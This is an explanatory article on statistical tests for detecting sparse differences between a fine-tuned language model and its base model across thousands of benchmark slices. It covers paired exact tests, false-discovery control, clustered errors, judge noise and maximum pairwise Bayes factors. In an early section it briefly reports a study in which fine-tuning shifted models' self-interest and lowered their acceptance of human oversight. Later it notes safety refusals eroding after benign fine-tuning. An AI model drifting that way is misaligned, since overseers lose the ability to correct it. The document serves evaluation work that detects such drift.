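# Sparse high-dimensional two-sample tests for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model across many benchmark slices

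## What is being compared, and what can go wrong

Sparse high-dimensional two-sample tests are used to test whether two populations differ when researchers measure thousands of quantities on each and expect any difference to show up in only a few. Genomics is a standard application. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) analyse a lung cancer data set with 12,533 genes and two types of tumour, where nobody knows beforehand which genes behave differently.

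A comparison of two language models can take the same form. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a narrower body of data, to make it better at some job. The model before this training is the base model, which may already be a finished chat assistant, and the model after it is the fine-tuned model. An evaluator gives both models the same benchmark, a large set of questions or tasks called items, and scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The items fall into slices, which are categories such as one subject, one skill or one type of request. For each slice, the evaluator gets a score for each model and the difference between the two scores.

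Fine-tuning can have side effects that nobody thinks to check for. For example, fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts might leave a model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged but damage its handling of dates. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that fixed benchmarks measure models along axes their curators chose, so they are poor at surfacing unexpected changes. Splitting a large benchmark into thousands of slices helps with part of this problem, because nobody has to guess the right slice in advance. It still can't reveal a change in something that no benchmark item tests.

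An overall score can hide such a change even when it covers only a few dimensions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested models for shifts in behaviour after fine-tuning. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, the overall score did not change, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted. A researcher can look at seven dimensions one by one, but doing the same for 5,000 slices creates other problems.

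### An average that misses the damage

In an invented example, a benchmark has 5,000 slices of 100 items each. An item flips when one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong. In an unchanged slice, about 5 items flip from right to wrong after fine-tuning and about 5 flip from wrong to right, so the flips roughly cancel. In each of ten other slices, the fine-tuned model gets worse, with 24 items flipping to wrong and only 4 to right, a net drop of 20 percentage points. The 10% flip rate in the unchanged slices is plausible. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports about that rate for models modified only to make them cheaper to run.

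| | Items | Losses | Gains | Net change (points) | Standard error (points) | Net change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchanged slice | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| One damaged slice | 100 | 24 | 4 | −20 | 5.3 | −3.8 |
| Whole benchmark | 500,000 | 25,190 | 24,990 | −0.04 | 0.045 | −0.9 |

The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error. Kübler and colleagues show that when losses and gains are equally likely, the variance of the difference in accuracy is the flip probability divided by the number of items. For the whole benchmark, this variance is 0.1 divided by 500,000, so the standard error, its square root, is 0.045 percentage points.

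The fine-tuned model gets 200 fewer answers right on the ten damaged slices, which lowers its average over all 500,000 items by 0.04 points. Chance alone moves the average by about that much. For the usual 5% test to detect a change four times out of five, the change must be at least 2.8 standard errors, a rule that Kaplan uses to state the smallest detectable shift. Here that is 0.125 points. Detecting the 0.04-point drop would take about ten times as many items, some 5 million, and the average still wouldn't show which slices were damaged.

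### Two kinds of null hypothesis

A two-sample test is a rule for deciding whether two sets of data come from populations that differ. It starts from a null hypothesis, normally that there is no difference, and rejects it if the data would be too surprising under it. Two null hypotheses matter here. The slice null is that the two models perform equally in one given slice. The global null is that they perform equally in every slice. Lee, You and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Two-sample Tests in High-dimension*, build their test on the link between the two: the global null is true if and only if every single slice null is true. (They write of coordinates of a vector, for instance genes. A slice plays that role here.)

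A difference between the models is sparse if it affects a small, unknown share of the slices, and dense if it affects many. A difference in 10 of 5,000 slices, or 0.2%, is very sparse. No one test is best for both kinds. According to Lee and colleagues, tests that add up squared differences tend to do well against many small differences, while tests that use the largest difference do well against a few big ones.

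One damaged slice has 28 flips, split 24 to 4. If the slice null were true, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 18 times in 100,000, so the p-value is 0.00018. (This is a version of McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after comparisons.) In general, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the calculation were true. It is not the probability that the null is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns that a tiny p-value can't be used to tell which assumption failed. With benchmarks, the model may have changed, or someone may have run the two models with different scoring scripts.

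A test errs when it rejects a true null (a false alarm, or type I error) or fails to reject a false one (a miss, or type II error). Power is the probability of rejecting a false null. In the running example, a two-sided 5% test on the overall average has a power of roughly one in seven.

### False alarms among 5,000 slices

Testing each slice separately, instead of averaging across slices, can produce a list made up mostly of false alarms. Donoho and Jin retell John Tukey's story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is delighted to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. In the benchmark, the unchanged slices would produce about 250 false alarms if each test has a true 5% error rate. Even if the tests also detected all ten damaged slices, 96% of the resulting list would be wrong.

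Statisticians measure this problem in two main ways. One is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the slices. The simplest way to hold it at 5% is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which for 5,000 slices gives a cut-off of 0.00001. The damaged slice has a p-value of 0.00018, 18 times the cut-off, so its 20-point drop is not detected, even though it is large.

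The false discovery rate, a less strict standard, is the expected share of false alarms among the slices that the evaluator reports as changed. An evaluator who holds it at 10% accepts that, on average, one reported slice in ten may be a false alarm, but finds more of the real changes. The review *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* describes this as the usual choice in genomics, where the family-wise standard loses too much power.

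The right procedure depends on whether the evaluator wants detection or naming. Detection means deciding whether any slice changed at all, which is a test of the global null. Naming means listing the slices that changed. Detection may be enough to justify delaying a release for more testing, but someone repairing the model needs the list. The two tasks also call for different error guarantees. Weak control, which guarantees the error rate only when every null is true, is enough for detection. Naming requires strong control, a guarantee that holds however many slices changed.

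Identifying which slices changed is harder than detecting that some did. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) describes a range of cases where the true differences are rare and weak, and a test can establish that some exist but no cut-off can separate them from the noise. An evaluator in that position would know that some slices had changed but could not reliably list them.

### What is random

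Calculating any p-value requires an assumption about what could have come out differently. Benchmark scores have up to three sources of randomness, and which ones count depends on the claim.

The first source of randomness is the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. On this view, the null hypothesis for a slice of 100 chemistry items is about chemistry skill in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets a random 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets a random 52. Even if neither model ever varies its answers, the second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

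If only the benchmark's own items matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public, the items count as fixed and the noise from sampling them disappears. If the models also never vary their answers, no randomness is left. Any slice with a net loss of one item has then changed by definition, and there is nothing to test, which few evaluators are likely to want.

Models usually generate text by sampling, though, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. In Miller's example, item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. With one answer per item, two thirds of the variance in the score comes from answer sampling, and taking two answers per item reduces the total variance by a third. Wang measured the noise from answer sampling and from the choice of items across many pairs of models, and found that answer sampling usually contributes more.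 Taking several answers per item can therefore be a good use of money.

Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in sampling) to zero doesn't fully solve this. Kübler and colleagues explain that rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic can change a model's response depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. Kaplan, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, saw scores for one unmodified model vary by up to about 3 points between server instances.

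A simple check is to run the same model twice and apply the whole comparison to the two runs, since the true difference is then zero. In Kaplan's version, on the self-interest questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance. This check covers only answer sampling, so it can't show how much a comparison between two different models would change with a different set of items.

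The training run is the third source of variation, and it matters only for some claims. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in random starting weights and the order of the training data, so researchers could measure how much results depend on those differences.

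How much a fine-tuned model's accuracy depends on the random seed seems to vary a lot by task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports accuracy over five random seeds for fine-tuning on standard language tasks. The variance was 18.22 on one task and 0.07 on another, which correspond to standard deviations of over 4 points and about a quarter of a point. Kaplan found that pairs of models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds agreed within their error bars.

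A researcher who wants to claim that a training recipe damages ten particular skills has to account for variation between training runs. A second run of the recipe might damage a different ten, and testing the first checkpoint on more items or sampling more answers from it would not reveal this. A company deciding whether to ship one fine-tuned checkpoint can ignore this variation, because it would ship only that checkpoint.

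### Changes that look like noise

Fine-tuning can lower a slice score even if the model knows as much as before. For example, the model may learn to wrap its answers in a friendly sentence when the scoring script accepts only a bare letter, or it may become more cautious and refuse a third of the medical items. Between two fixed checkpoints, such a drop is a real difference rather than noise. It would appear again with fresh items and fresh answers, so a correct test should reject the slice null. Rejection doesn't show whether the model lost a skill or only changed how it responds, so the evaluator has to read the answers to find out.

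The reverse mistake is to treat every visible shift in refusals as real. One of Kaplan's models refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. The comparison used only 35 questions, too few to detect shifts smaller than 11 points at best, so the 8-point drop can't be distinguished from noise. It may still be real, and other studies have found that safety training eroded after benign fine-tuning.

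### Exact equality and margins

The slice null, as defined so far, requires exactly equal performance. This is rarely true after fine-tuning, which slightly changes the probabilities of many outputs and would leave a model's expected score in a slice unchanged only by coincidence. Statisticians have made this objection to null hypotheses for decades. *REACT to NHST* (2023) quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who argued that the null is always false in the real world, so a large enough sample will always reject it.

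How much this matters depends on the sample size behind each test. Suppose fine-tuning lowered the score on every slice by 0.2 points, too little to matter in practice. That drop is more than 4 standard errors of the overall average, so a test on the average would strongly reject the hypothesis of no difference. In a single slice of 100 items, it is only about 0.06 standard errors, too small to detect. Tests of individual slices are therefore unlikely to reject because of trivial differences at this size, but would become more likely to with thousands of items per slice.

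The alternative is to build a margin, the smallest change that would matter in practice, into the hypothesis. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for fine-tuned models, with the null hypothesis that the distance between the two models' behaviour is at most some tolerance ε. A regulator who has certified one specific model might set ε to zero, while a developer who keeps fine-tuning might allow more. With a margin, a sparse difference means that a few slices moved by more than the margin and the rest by less, which is more realistic than requiring that the rest did not move at all.

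With a margin of 5 points, the damaged slice in the running example is 3.8 standard errors from zero but only 2.8 from the edge of the margin, so the evidence that it changed by a meaningful amount is much weaker than the evidence that it changed at all. The margin must be fixed and justified on practical grounds before the data are seen, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) recommends. The paper distinguishes a minimum-effect test, which looks for evidence that a change exceeds the margin, from an equivalence test, which looks for evidence that the change lies inside it.

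Only an equivalence test, or a confidence interval used for the same purpose, can support the claim that a slice has not changed by an amount that matters. A large p-value from an ordinary test can't, because the slice may just have too few items to detect a change. If a slice of 100 items has 5 losses and 5 gains, the measured difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval, which is the one equivalence tests use, extends about 5.2 points either side. That is slightly too wide to rule out a 5-point change.

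## Measuring the difference inside one slice

Any test across thousands of slices starts from a measure of how strongly the two models differ in each one. The simplest measure compares the gap in accuracy with the two models' separate error bars, but this wastes information because both models answered the same items.

Suppose both models score 50% on a slice of 100 items. Each accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, so if the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 7.1 points. In fact an unlucky draw of hard items lowers both scores and mostly leaves the difference alone. In symbols,

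Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is large when the models agree about which items are hard. With a flip rate of 10%, the standard error of the difference is only 3.2 points. Kübler and colleagues use the same accuracy and flip rate to show that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An evaluator who ignored it would need five times as many items for the same precision.

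The gain from pairing depends on how similar the models are. If two models each score 50% and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about half the items, and pairing won't help. A fine-tuned model and its base usually disagree much less often. Pairing helps even with less closely related models. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level without pairing, and by 8 points with it.

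### The exact test

A paired comparison sorts the items into a 2×2 table. For the damaged slice in the running example, if the base model gets half the items right, the table is:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Base model wrong | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The models agree on 72 items, so only the 28 flips are evidence about which model is better. Kübler and colleagues describe these with the flip probability *p*, the chance that the models' scores differ on an item, and the degradation probability *q*, the chance that a flip is a loss. The drop in accuracy is *p*(2*q* − 1), which here is 0.28 × (2 × 0.857 − 1) = 0.20. The fine-tuned model is worse exactly when *q* is above one half, so the slice null is *q* = 1/2, whatever the value of *p*.

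The damaged slice's p-value of 0.00018 comes from an exact coin-toss calculation. Given the number of flips, the number of losses under the slice null follows Binomial(flips, 1/2). There are 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equally likely sequences of 28 tosses, and 24,158 of them have 24 or more heads. This share is 0.00009, and counting the equally extreme splits in the other direction doubles it. Quinn McNemar's original 1947 test used an approximate distribution instead.

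Kübler and colleagues don't double the one-sided p-value, because they only look for degradation. This is legitimate if the evaluator decides beforehand to ignore improvements. The running example stays two-sided because fine-tuning can also raise scores on unexpected slices, and an evaluator may want to know about those gains.

Items on which the models agree provide no evidence of a difference, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran a base model ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 hard exam-style questions. The score never changed on 5,604 of the questions. Dropping those would still have kept 86% and 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. This filter seems riskier for fine-tuning. Compression acts a bit like added noise, so it mostly affects items that the base model already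 scored inconsistently on. Fine-tuning could damage a skill and cause failures on items that the base model always gets right, which the filter would have removed.

### Flips when nothing has changed

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on several Llama and Mistral models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. Some of the modified versions were theoretically lossless, meaning they should compute the same thing as the original: a plain rerun, different serving software, one GPU instead of eight, and an older type of GPU. Other versions stored numbers at lower precision to save memory. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all items pooled, one of three ways the researchers combine benchmarks.

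| Version | Flip rate | Losses | Gains | Net change (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Older GPU type | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

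The lossless changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of items, and the test flagged none of these changes. In the plain rerun, almost all the flips were on MATH, a set of competition problems, where 6.6% of items flipped. Three more were on an instruction-following benchmark, and the other four benchmarks had none. Long worked solutions probably give tiny rounding differences more chances to grow. An evaluator with a slice of 100 such problems can expect six or seven flips from rerunning the same model.

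The two 8-bit versions have almost the same flip rate, but one has balanced flips and the other has 199 more losses than gains. Under a rule of thumb from earlier work, that a flip rate of 5% or more indicates damage, both would count as damaged. Kübler and colleagues object that the flip rate has no principled null hypothesis, since unmodified models flip too, while the share of flips that are losses has an obvious null value of one half. This seems right for detecting a net loss, but balanced flips don't prove that nothing changed. A model that got worse at half the items in a slice and better at the other half would pass the test, and only finer slices would reveal the change.

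With this many items, the test is sensitive enough to detect a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (p = 0.025). A single slice has far fewer items, so the test is less sensitive there. In the older-GPU run, one benchmark of 756 reasoning problems had four flips, and although all four were gains, the two-sided p-value was 0.125.

### The 18-flip limit

The smallest two-sided p-value that *d* flips can give is 2^(1−*d*), which occurs when they are all losses or all gains. The family-wise cut-off for 5,000 slices is 0.00001. The smallest possible p-value is 0.000015 with 17 flips and 0.0000076 with 18, so a slice needs at least 18 flips to pass.

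An ordinary slice in the running example has 10 flips, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.002, almost 200 times the cut-off. Even if all ten flips were losses, the procedure could not report the resulting 10-point drop.

Real damage adds flips, so the limit doesn't rule out detection. The damaged slice has 24 losses and 4 gains, but with 28 flips, detection requires a split of at least 26 to 2. If the gains stayed at 4, the slice would need 30 losses, a drop of 26 points.

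Adding items to the damaged slice makes the change much easier to detect. With 200 items and the same rates, the slice would have 48 losses and 8 gains, with a p-value of about 0.00000005. Merging it with an unchanged neighbour would instead give 29 losses and 9 gains, with a p-value of 0.0017, which is higher than for the damaged slice alone.

Small counts also make the test conservative at looser cut-offs. With 10 flips, a 9-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.021 and an 8-to-2 split has a p-value of 0.109, and no value between them is possible. A nominal 5% test therefore has a true false-alarm rate of about 2% in slices like these. Across the 4,990 unchanged slices, it would produce about 110 false alarms, compared with 250 at a true 5% rate.

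### Items that share a passage

The coin-toss calculation assumes that flips are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by including several questions about one passage, one template filled in with different numbers, or several paraphrases of one question. If the fine-tuned model misreads a passage, it may get eight related items wrong, and the test will count that one mistake as eight independent ones.

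The usual correction is to multiply the naive variance of the slice difference by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per passage and ρ is the correlation between the score differences of any two items from the same passage. With 10 items per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the true standard error is 1.67 times the naive one.

This does the most harm at strict cut-offs. A p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to 4.42 standard errors. An evaluator who ignores the correlation and applies that cut-off is really using 4.42/1.67 = 2.64 standard errors, which chance alone exceeds in about 0.8% of cases. About 41 of 5,000 unchanged slices would be flagged, when the evaluator was aiming for a 5% chance of even one. (This calculation uses the normal approximation, so it applies to slices with plenty of flips. In slices with about ten, the 18-flip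 limit would block most of these alarms, and the problem would appear at looser cut-offs: a nominal 5% test would behave like a 24% one.)

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat passages instead of items as the independent units. If *D* is the score difference on an item and D̄ is its average over the *n* items in the slice, the formula is

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ over passages of [ Σ over items in the passage of (*D* − D̄) ]² ).

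The inner sum comes before the squaring, so differences in the same direction within a passage add up to a large square, while unrelated ones mostly cancel.

The correction can be large. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, a reading benchmark with about 16 questions per passage, 1.88 times on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading benchmark. These figures are for one model's score. The inflation should usually be smaller in a paired comparison, because difficulty shared by both models cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

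In Kaplan's study of fine-tuned models, which used six paraphrases of each question, the design effect for paired differences ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 over six comparisons. It was lowest for a fine-tuned model with no detectable shift and rose steadily with the size of the shift, which reached 43 points. This makes sense if a real change affects some questions, along with all their paraphrases, much more than others. If the pattern holds generally, a correlation of 0.2 is too pessimistic for unchanged slices, and clustering mainly makes damaged slices harder to detect. However, six comparisons on 30 questions are limited evidence.

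Some evaluators handle the grouping with a mixed model, a regression that gives each question and each group of questions its own random effect. Leaving out the question effect can lose the benefit of pairing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for the subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 of a paired test. This mixed model still assumes that a hard subject or passage is equally hard for every model, so the subject and passage effects cancel in the difference between two models. To allow for flips that come in groups, the evaluator has to add a term that lets each passage affect the two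 models differently.

A slice of 100 items on ten passages has only ten independent units, and no formula can increase that number. An exact test that treats each passage's net result as one coin toss can't give a p-value below 2^(1−10), or about 0.002, so the 18-flip minimum becomes an 18-passage minimum. A benchmark that asks one or two questions on each of many passages is therefore much better for this test than one that asks many questions on a few passages.

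### Several answers per item

Miller splits the variance of a paired difference into two parts, one from the choice of items and one from answer sampling. The sampling part is divided by *K*, the number of answers from each model, and the total is then divided by the number of items. How much a larger *K* reduces the variance therefore depends on the relative sizes of the two parts. On a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half of that from answer sampling. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on software tasks. A fine-tuned model and its base are also closely related, so a low ratio is plausible for them.

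In an unchanged slice of the running example, the variance per item is 0.1. If the choice of items contributes 0.02 of this and answer sampling contributes 0.08, collecting four answers per item from each model would lower the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.0. More answers could lower it further, but not below 1.4.

Slices with the same accuracy can differ in how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated answers to the same question. *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance for AI evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On a task about logical validity, the questions were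 closer in difficulty, but the answers to each one varied more. Collecting more answers per question would therefore help more on the logic task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

Counting repeated answers as new items overstates the evidence. If an evaluator runs the damaged slice three times with deterministic models, the answers are the same each time. Counting all three runs turns 24 losses and 4 gains into 72 and 12, and the p-value falls from 0.00018 to about 1 in 70 billion. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's answers to an item first, which gives fractional scores such as 0.75.

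The binomial distribution does not apply to fractional scores, so a permutation test is used instead. If the models are equivalent, swapping their labels on any item should make no difference. The test therefore gives the score difference on each item a random sign, recalculates the average, and repeats this *m* times. If *k* of the shuffled averages are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). On right-or-wrong data, the results matched the exact test to within 0.001.

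With *m* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1). Kübler and colleagues used 100,000 shuffles and saw no practical need for more. That is reasonable for one benchmark, but with 5,000 slices the cut-off is 0.00001, so a slice would pass only if none of its 100,000 shuffles matched the real result. An evaluator would want at least a million shuffles per slice. One advantage of fractional scores is that fewer items tie exactly, so more of them count towards the minimum of 18.

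When the model answers a multiple-choice item with a single token, the evaluator can score the probability that the model gives to the correct choice, which takes less computation than sampling repeated answers. Miller points out that this removes answer-sampling noise completely. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce that noise. In his example of evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to zero rounds each item's chance of a correct answer to 0 or 1. This triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4, and sampling more answers per item can't reduce that variance.

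### Graded scores and judges

Some items have graded scores, such as the share of words an answer has in common with a reference answer. Converting these scores to right or wrong discards evidence. Kübler and colleagues compared a 4-bit model with the original on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The permutation test on the graded scores gave a p-value of 0.00001. Counting any score above one half as right gave 0.042, and counting only which model scored higher on each item gave 0.023. Only the first result would remain significant after correcting for thousands of slices.

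Graded scores often come from another language model acting as a judge, which adds noise. The noise from the judge's inconsistency seems to be small. In Kaplan's (2026) earlier study of methods that make models cheaper to run, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a judge rated 20% of the answers twice on a seven-point scale. The two ratings agreed exactly 86% of the time, and the judge's inconsistency made up 8% of the variance of a paired score. Kaplan's estimate in the fine-tuning study was 2% to 16%. On these figures, an evaluator gains more from adding questions than from using a more consistent judge.

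The choice of judge is a bigger problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 answers for safety. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. In the paper's safety and political ideology examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. Adding items doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of one judge's opinion. When Messing scored pairs of chatbot answers with a single judge and prompt, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs, less often than with 100 pairs.

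These figures probably overstate the problem for a paired comparison. If a judge is equally strict with both models, its strictness lowers both scores and cancels in the difference. But its reaction to something that fine-tuning changed, such as longer or more casual answers, remains in the difference. Messing doesn't estimate this interaction between judge and model, so its size can't be read from his percentages. Scoring a sample of the answers with a second judge from a different model family is a reasonable check. Kaplan did this with two further judges, and both ranked the modified models in the same order as the first.

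### Comparing a model with itself

Running the base model twice checks for false alarms and shows how many flips to expect when nothing has changed. Kaplan's unmodified model had the same outcome on both runs for only 31 of 40 hard maths and programming items at a temperature of 0.7. At that rate, a slice of 100 items would have about 22 flips, more than twice the number in the running example, and the standard error would be 4.7 points instead of 3.2.

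Kaplan also used the second run to halve the noise from the base model, by comparing each modified model with the average of the two base runs. This matters most when an evaluator compares several fine-tuned models with the same base. In a pilot with only one base run, a lucky run made every modified model look worse, and their scores had a correlation of 0.49. With two runs, the correlation fell to 0.12.

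Kaplan also included a version that ran on different software but provably had the same output distribution as the original, apart from rounding. During development, it exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. Evaluators of fine-tuned models could run a similar check by loading the base model through the fine-tuned model's serving code, with an add-on that leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

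Comparing a model with itself can miss clustering among items that share a passage. A model's random errors on different items are normally independent, even when the items are related, so two runs of one model can show independent flips on a benchmark where flips between two different models would cluster. Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds are a stricter test, because they can differ in how they process a whole passage. Wang compared such pairs and found significant differences more often than chance predicts on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and less often on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The excess on Natural Questions could come from real differences between the training runs or from clustered flips, and the p-values alone aren't enough to tell which.

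## How the divide-and-conquer Bayes factor works

Once every slice has its own measure of difference, the evaluator needs a rule for combining thousands of these measures into one decision about the global null. Lee, You and Lin (2024), in *Bayesian Optimal Two-Sample Tests for High-Dimensional Gaussian Populations*, compute a separate Bayes factor for each coordinate and keep only the largest. In the paper's 2021 preprint, they use the same test statistic but tune it differently.

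A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The hypothesis that two means differ doesn't specify the size of the difference, so the calculation averages over a prior, a distribution that gives each possible size a weight before the data are seen. With this averaging, a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a difference means the data are ten times as probable if the means differ as if they are equal. By a common convention, 10 counts as strong evidence, and Lee and colleagues use it as their default threshold.

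### Why a single Bayes factor fails

The test compares two groups of observations, for instance patients with two types of tumour. Each observation is a list of *p* numbers, such as the activity of *p* genes in one patient. (Benchmark items are different, since each belongs to only one slice.) The model is

X₁, …, X_{n₁} ~ N(μ₁, Σ) and Y₁, …, Y_{n₂} ~ N(μ₂, Σ),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two lists of *p* means, and the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. Both groups share the same Σ. The global null is μ₁ = μ₂, and *n* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ is the total number of observations.

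The obvious Bayesian approach is to put priors on both mean vectors and on the whole of Σ, and to calculate one Bayes factor. Zoh, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *A Powerful Bayesian Test for Equality of Means in High Dimensions*, show that with standard priors this has a simple formula, in which the data appear only through

(Ȳ − X̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (Ȳ − X̄).

This is the squared distance between the two group averages, measured relative to the noise in each direction. S is the sample estimate of Σ, and the formula needs its inverse.

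That inverse doesn't exist when there are more than *n* − 2 coordinates, because *n* observations can vary in at most *n* − 2 independent directions once the two group averages are subtracted. With 5,000 coordinates and 200 observations, S contains variation in 198 directions and none in the other 4,802, so measuring distance relative to the noise there means dividing by zero. The real noise in those directions is presumably not zero, but 200 observations are too few to estimate it. Although a more informative prior on Σ would supply the missing information, the researcher would have to specify a matrix with 12.5 million distinct entries, and Zoh and colleagues found that the power of such a test depended heavily on that choice.

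They solve this by first multiplying each observation by a random matrix, which replaces the *p* original numbers with *m* random mixtures of them, where *m* is small enough for the inverse to exist. For 1,000 coordinates and 140 observations, their rule gives *m* = 62. They then calculate the joint Bayes factor on the mixtures. They choose the width of its prior to maximise power, and set the threshold so that the test rejects exactly when a classical F-test would.

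Two random matrices can lead to opposite conclusions, so the final test uses thousands of them. It calculates the share of projections whose Bayes factor passes the threshold, and rejects the null if this share is higher than in 95% of data sets simulated under the null. Lee and colleagues' criticism that the method relies on a single projection applies only to the individual Bayes factors, not to the final test. *An approximate Bayes factor based high dimensional MANOVA using random projections* (2022), which compares several groups at once, also combines many projections because the result from a single one can be misleading.

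In the simulations of Zoh and colleagues, projection did slightly worse than sum-type tests when the coordinates were uncorrelated, and sometimes much better when the correlations were complicated. It is less suited to sparse differences because each projected coordinate mixes changed and unchanged coordinates. A random projection from 1,000 dimensions to 62 keeps, on average, about 6% of the squared difference between the means, and a rejection doesn't show which coordinates differ. The result can also depend on how the random matrices are generated. On a data set of mouse intestinal tissue with 2,000 genes and only three samples per group, the test was significant with one method and not with the other.

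### One coordinate at a time

Lee and colleagues avoid the inverse by analyzing each coordinate separately. For coordinate *j*, the data are two samples of single numbers with means μ₁ⱼ and μ₂ⱼ and a common variance σⱼⱼ. The priors are as follows.

| | Prior on the means | Prior on the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Means equal | μⱼ ~ N(Z̄ⱼ, σⱼⱼ/(*n*γ)) | proportional to 1/σⱼⱼ |
| Means differ | μ₁ⱼ ~ N(X̄ⱼ, σⱼⱼ/(*n*₁γ)), μ₂ⱼ ~ N(Ȳⱼ, σⱼⱼ/(*n*₂γ)) | proportional to 1/σⱼⱼ |

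Here X̄ⱼ and Ȳⱼ are the observed group averages and Z̄ⱼ is the average of all the data. The constant γ sets the width of the priors:

γ = (*n* ∨ *p*)^(−α),

where *n* ∨ *p* is the larger of *n* and *p*, and α is a positive number that the user chooses. A larger α gives a smaller γ and so a wider prior.

The priors are made very wide to penalise the alternative, because a hypothesis that spreads its probability over a huge range assigns little to the values that actually occur. With 5,000 coordinates, 100 observations per group and α = 2.01, the prior for each group's mean has a standard deviation about 520 times that of the data, which is far wider than is plausible for real genes.

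The Bayes factor then has a closed form:

log Bⱼ = ½ log(γ/(1 + γ)) + (*n*/2) log[ *n*σ̂²_Z / (*n*₁σ̂²_X + *n*₂σ̂²_Y) ].

In the last term, *n*σ̂²_Z is the sum of squared deviations from the common average, and the denominator is the sum of squared deviations from each group's own average. Both terms come from simple integrals. Averaging the likelihood over a normal prior centred on the sample mean multiplies its peak value by √(γ/(1 + γ)). The alternative has two means and the null has one, so one factor remains in the ratio. Averaging over the variance then turns each likelihood into its sum of squares raised to the power −*n*/2.

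The final statistic is the maximum pairwise Bayes factor (mxPBF),

mxPBF = max(B₁, …, Bₚ),

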